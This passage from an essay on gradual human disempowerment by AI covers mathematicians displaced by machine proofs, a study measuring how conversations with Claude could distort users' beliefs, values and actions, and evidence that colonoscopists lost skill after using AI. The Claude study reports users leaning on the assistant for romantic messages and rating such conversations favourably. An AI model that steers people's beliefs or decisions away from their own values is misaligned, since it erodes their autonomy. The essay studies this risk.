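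On Tuomela's account, this helps the community survive, because a group can outlast a change in its goals if the new goals grow out of the old ones and the members accept them together. The medallists' declaration drew thousands of signatures within a week, which is some evidence of acceptance but weaker evidence that the signers would be content to spend their careers interpreting proofs found by machines. A mathematician who wanted to be the first to prove the Riemann hypothesis has lost that possibility for good, somewhat as a Crow warrior lost the possibility of counting coup. Unlike him, she can still explore the same subject, teach it and find out why the hypothesis is true.

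People still play and watch chess decades after computers surpassed the best humans, which is somewhat encouraging for mathematicians. But chess spectators pay to see people compete, whereas governments fund mathematics partly for its results. If AI systems supply those results, mathematicians will have to persuade someone to fund their work for the sake of human understanding.

Mathematics is also more fragile than a civilization in one way. A society gains members through birth, but mathematics has to recruit them by offering posts. If the posts disappear, the profession could dwindle within a generation, even if every current mathematician lived on. A civilization would not end that way, but the people who work in its courts and laboratories could have no human successors.

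### People who ask Claude what to do

Mathematicians could at least see what was happening and protest. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for less visible losses in 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, and the other two had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

Under one definition, a person is disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are not really her own, or her actions do not fit her values. Suppose she wants to save a forest and asks an AI system to write her comment to the planning office. If the comment does not express her position, she has lost some power in this sense, even though she could have written it herself.

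An AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one graded the rest from "none" to "severe". Transcripts rarely reveal a person's real values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for harm. They also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user regretting a message she had sent.

| Kind of distortion | Conversations with severe potential | Conversations with signs that it happened |
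|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgments | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | None found |
| Actions | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | 0.018% |

Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in about one conversation in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 percent of those about software. In one group of conversations, users kept their role as partners but relied on Claude for much of the courting. They asked for complete romantic messages, with emojis and instructions on how long to wait before sending them, and returned for the next one over 50 to 100 exchanges.

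Users also gave more favourable ratings than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. This counts against the idea that people would resist losing influence, since some seem to like it at the time. In a separate sample of rated conversations, the potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not say why, because the kinds of people who left ratings may have changed.

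The grades are approximate. The model came within one level of human graders over 95 percent of the time, but on a scale of only four levels. The cases are so rare that even occasional false alarms could make up much of the total. But actual harm is probably undercounted, because many people who regret following Claude's advice never go back to tell it so.

The study covers one week of one company's consumer product and doesn't compare it with advice from friends, horoscopes or search engines. It also measures something narrower than the influence that concerned Kulveit and colleagues, since people could understand their situation and act on their own values while having no say over their government. Sharma and colleagues suggest a link between the two. If teams of people and AI systems outcompete people working alone, and the people in those teams defer too readily to AI, important work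 could stop reflecting human values before AI systems work independently.

They also distinguish losing a skill from losing power. A sailor who has forgotten how to navigate by the stars but has GPS can still go where she wants. Whether she can take over navigation again matters only if the GPS fails.

### Whether doctors keep their skills

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) tested what happens when doctors who have been using AI work without it in colonoscopy, the examination of the bowel with a camera. The study covered four centres in Poland that, at the end of 2021, introduced an AI system that marks possible polyps on the screen. The researchers compared examinations without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with examinations without AI in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had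 performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 patients. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4 percent of the 648 patients they examined without AI. The difference was 6 percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

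The doctors may have become less attentive because they had grown used to a system that pointed things out. But the researchers did not randomly assign centres to adopt AI, so something else could have changed at the same time. The centres performed 795 colonoscopies in the earlier period and 1,382 in the later one, including those with AI, so the doctors may have been more hurried. Loss of unaided skill alone would not easily explain why, even with AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of patients, a lower rate than before the centres adopted it.

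A stronger replication would assign some centres to introduce AI later than others and follow the same doctors over time at each centre. It would also withdraw the AI for several months to see whether detection recovered. Budzyń and colleagues measured the fall in detection but not any recovery, and recovery matters more for a society that wants to take a function back from AI.

If AI did cause the fall, the doctors became less skilled even though they performed almost half of their later examinations without AI. They could still do the work without it, although less well, so people could still take the function back. But these doctors had learned their skill before the system arrived. After forty years with AI in its clinic, the town would have to rely on doctors who had never worked without it, unless it had kept training people to do so even though they might never need to.
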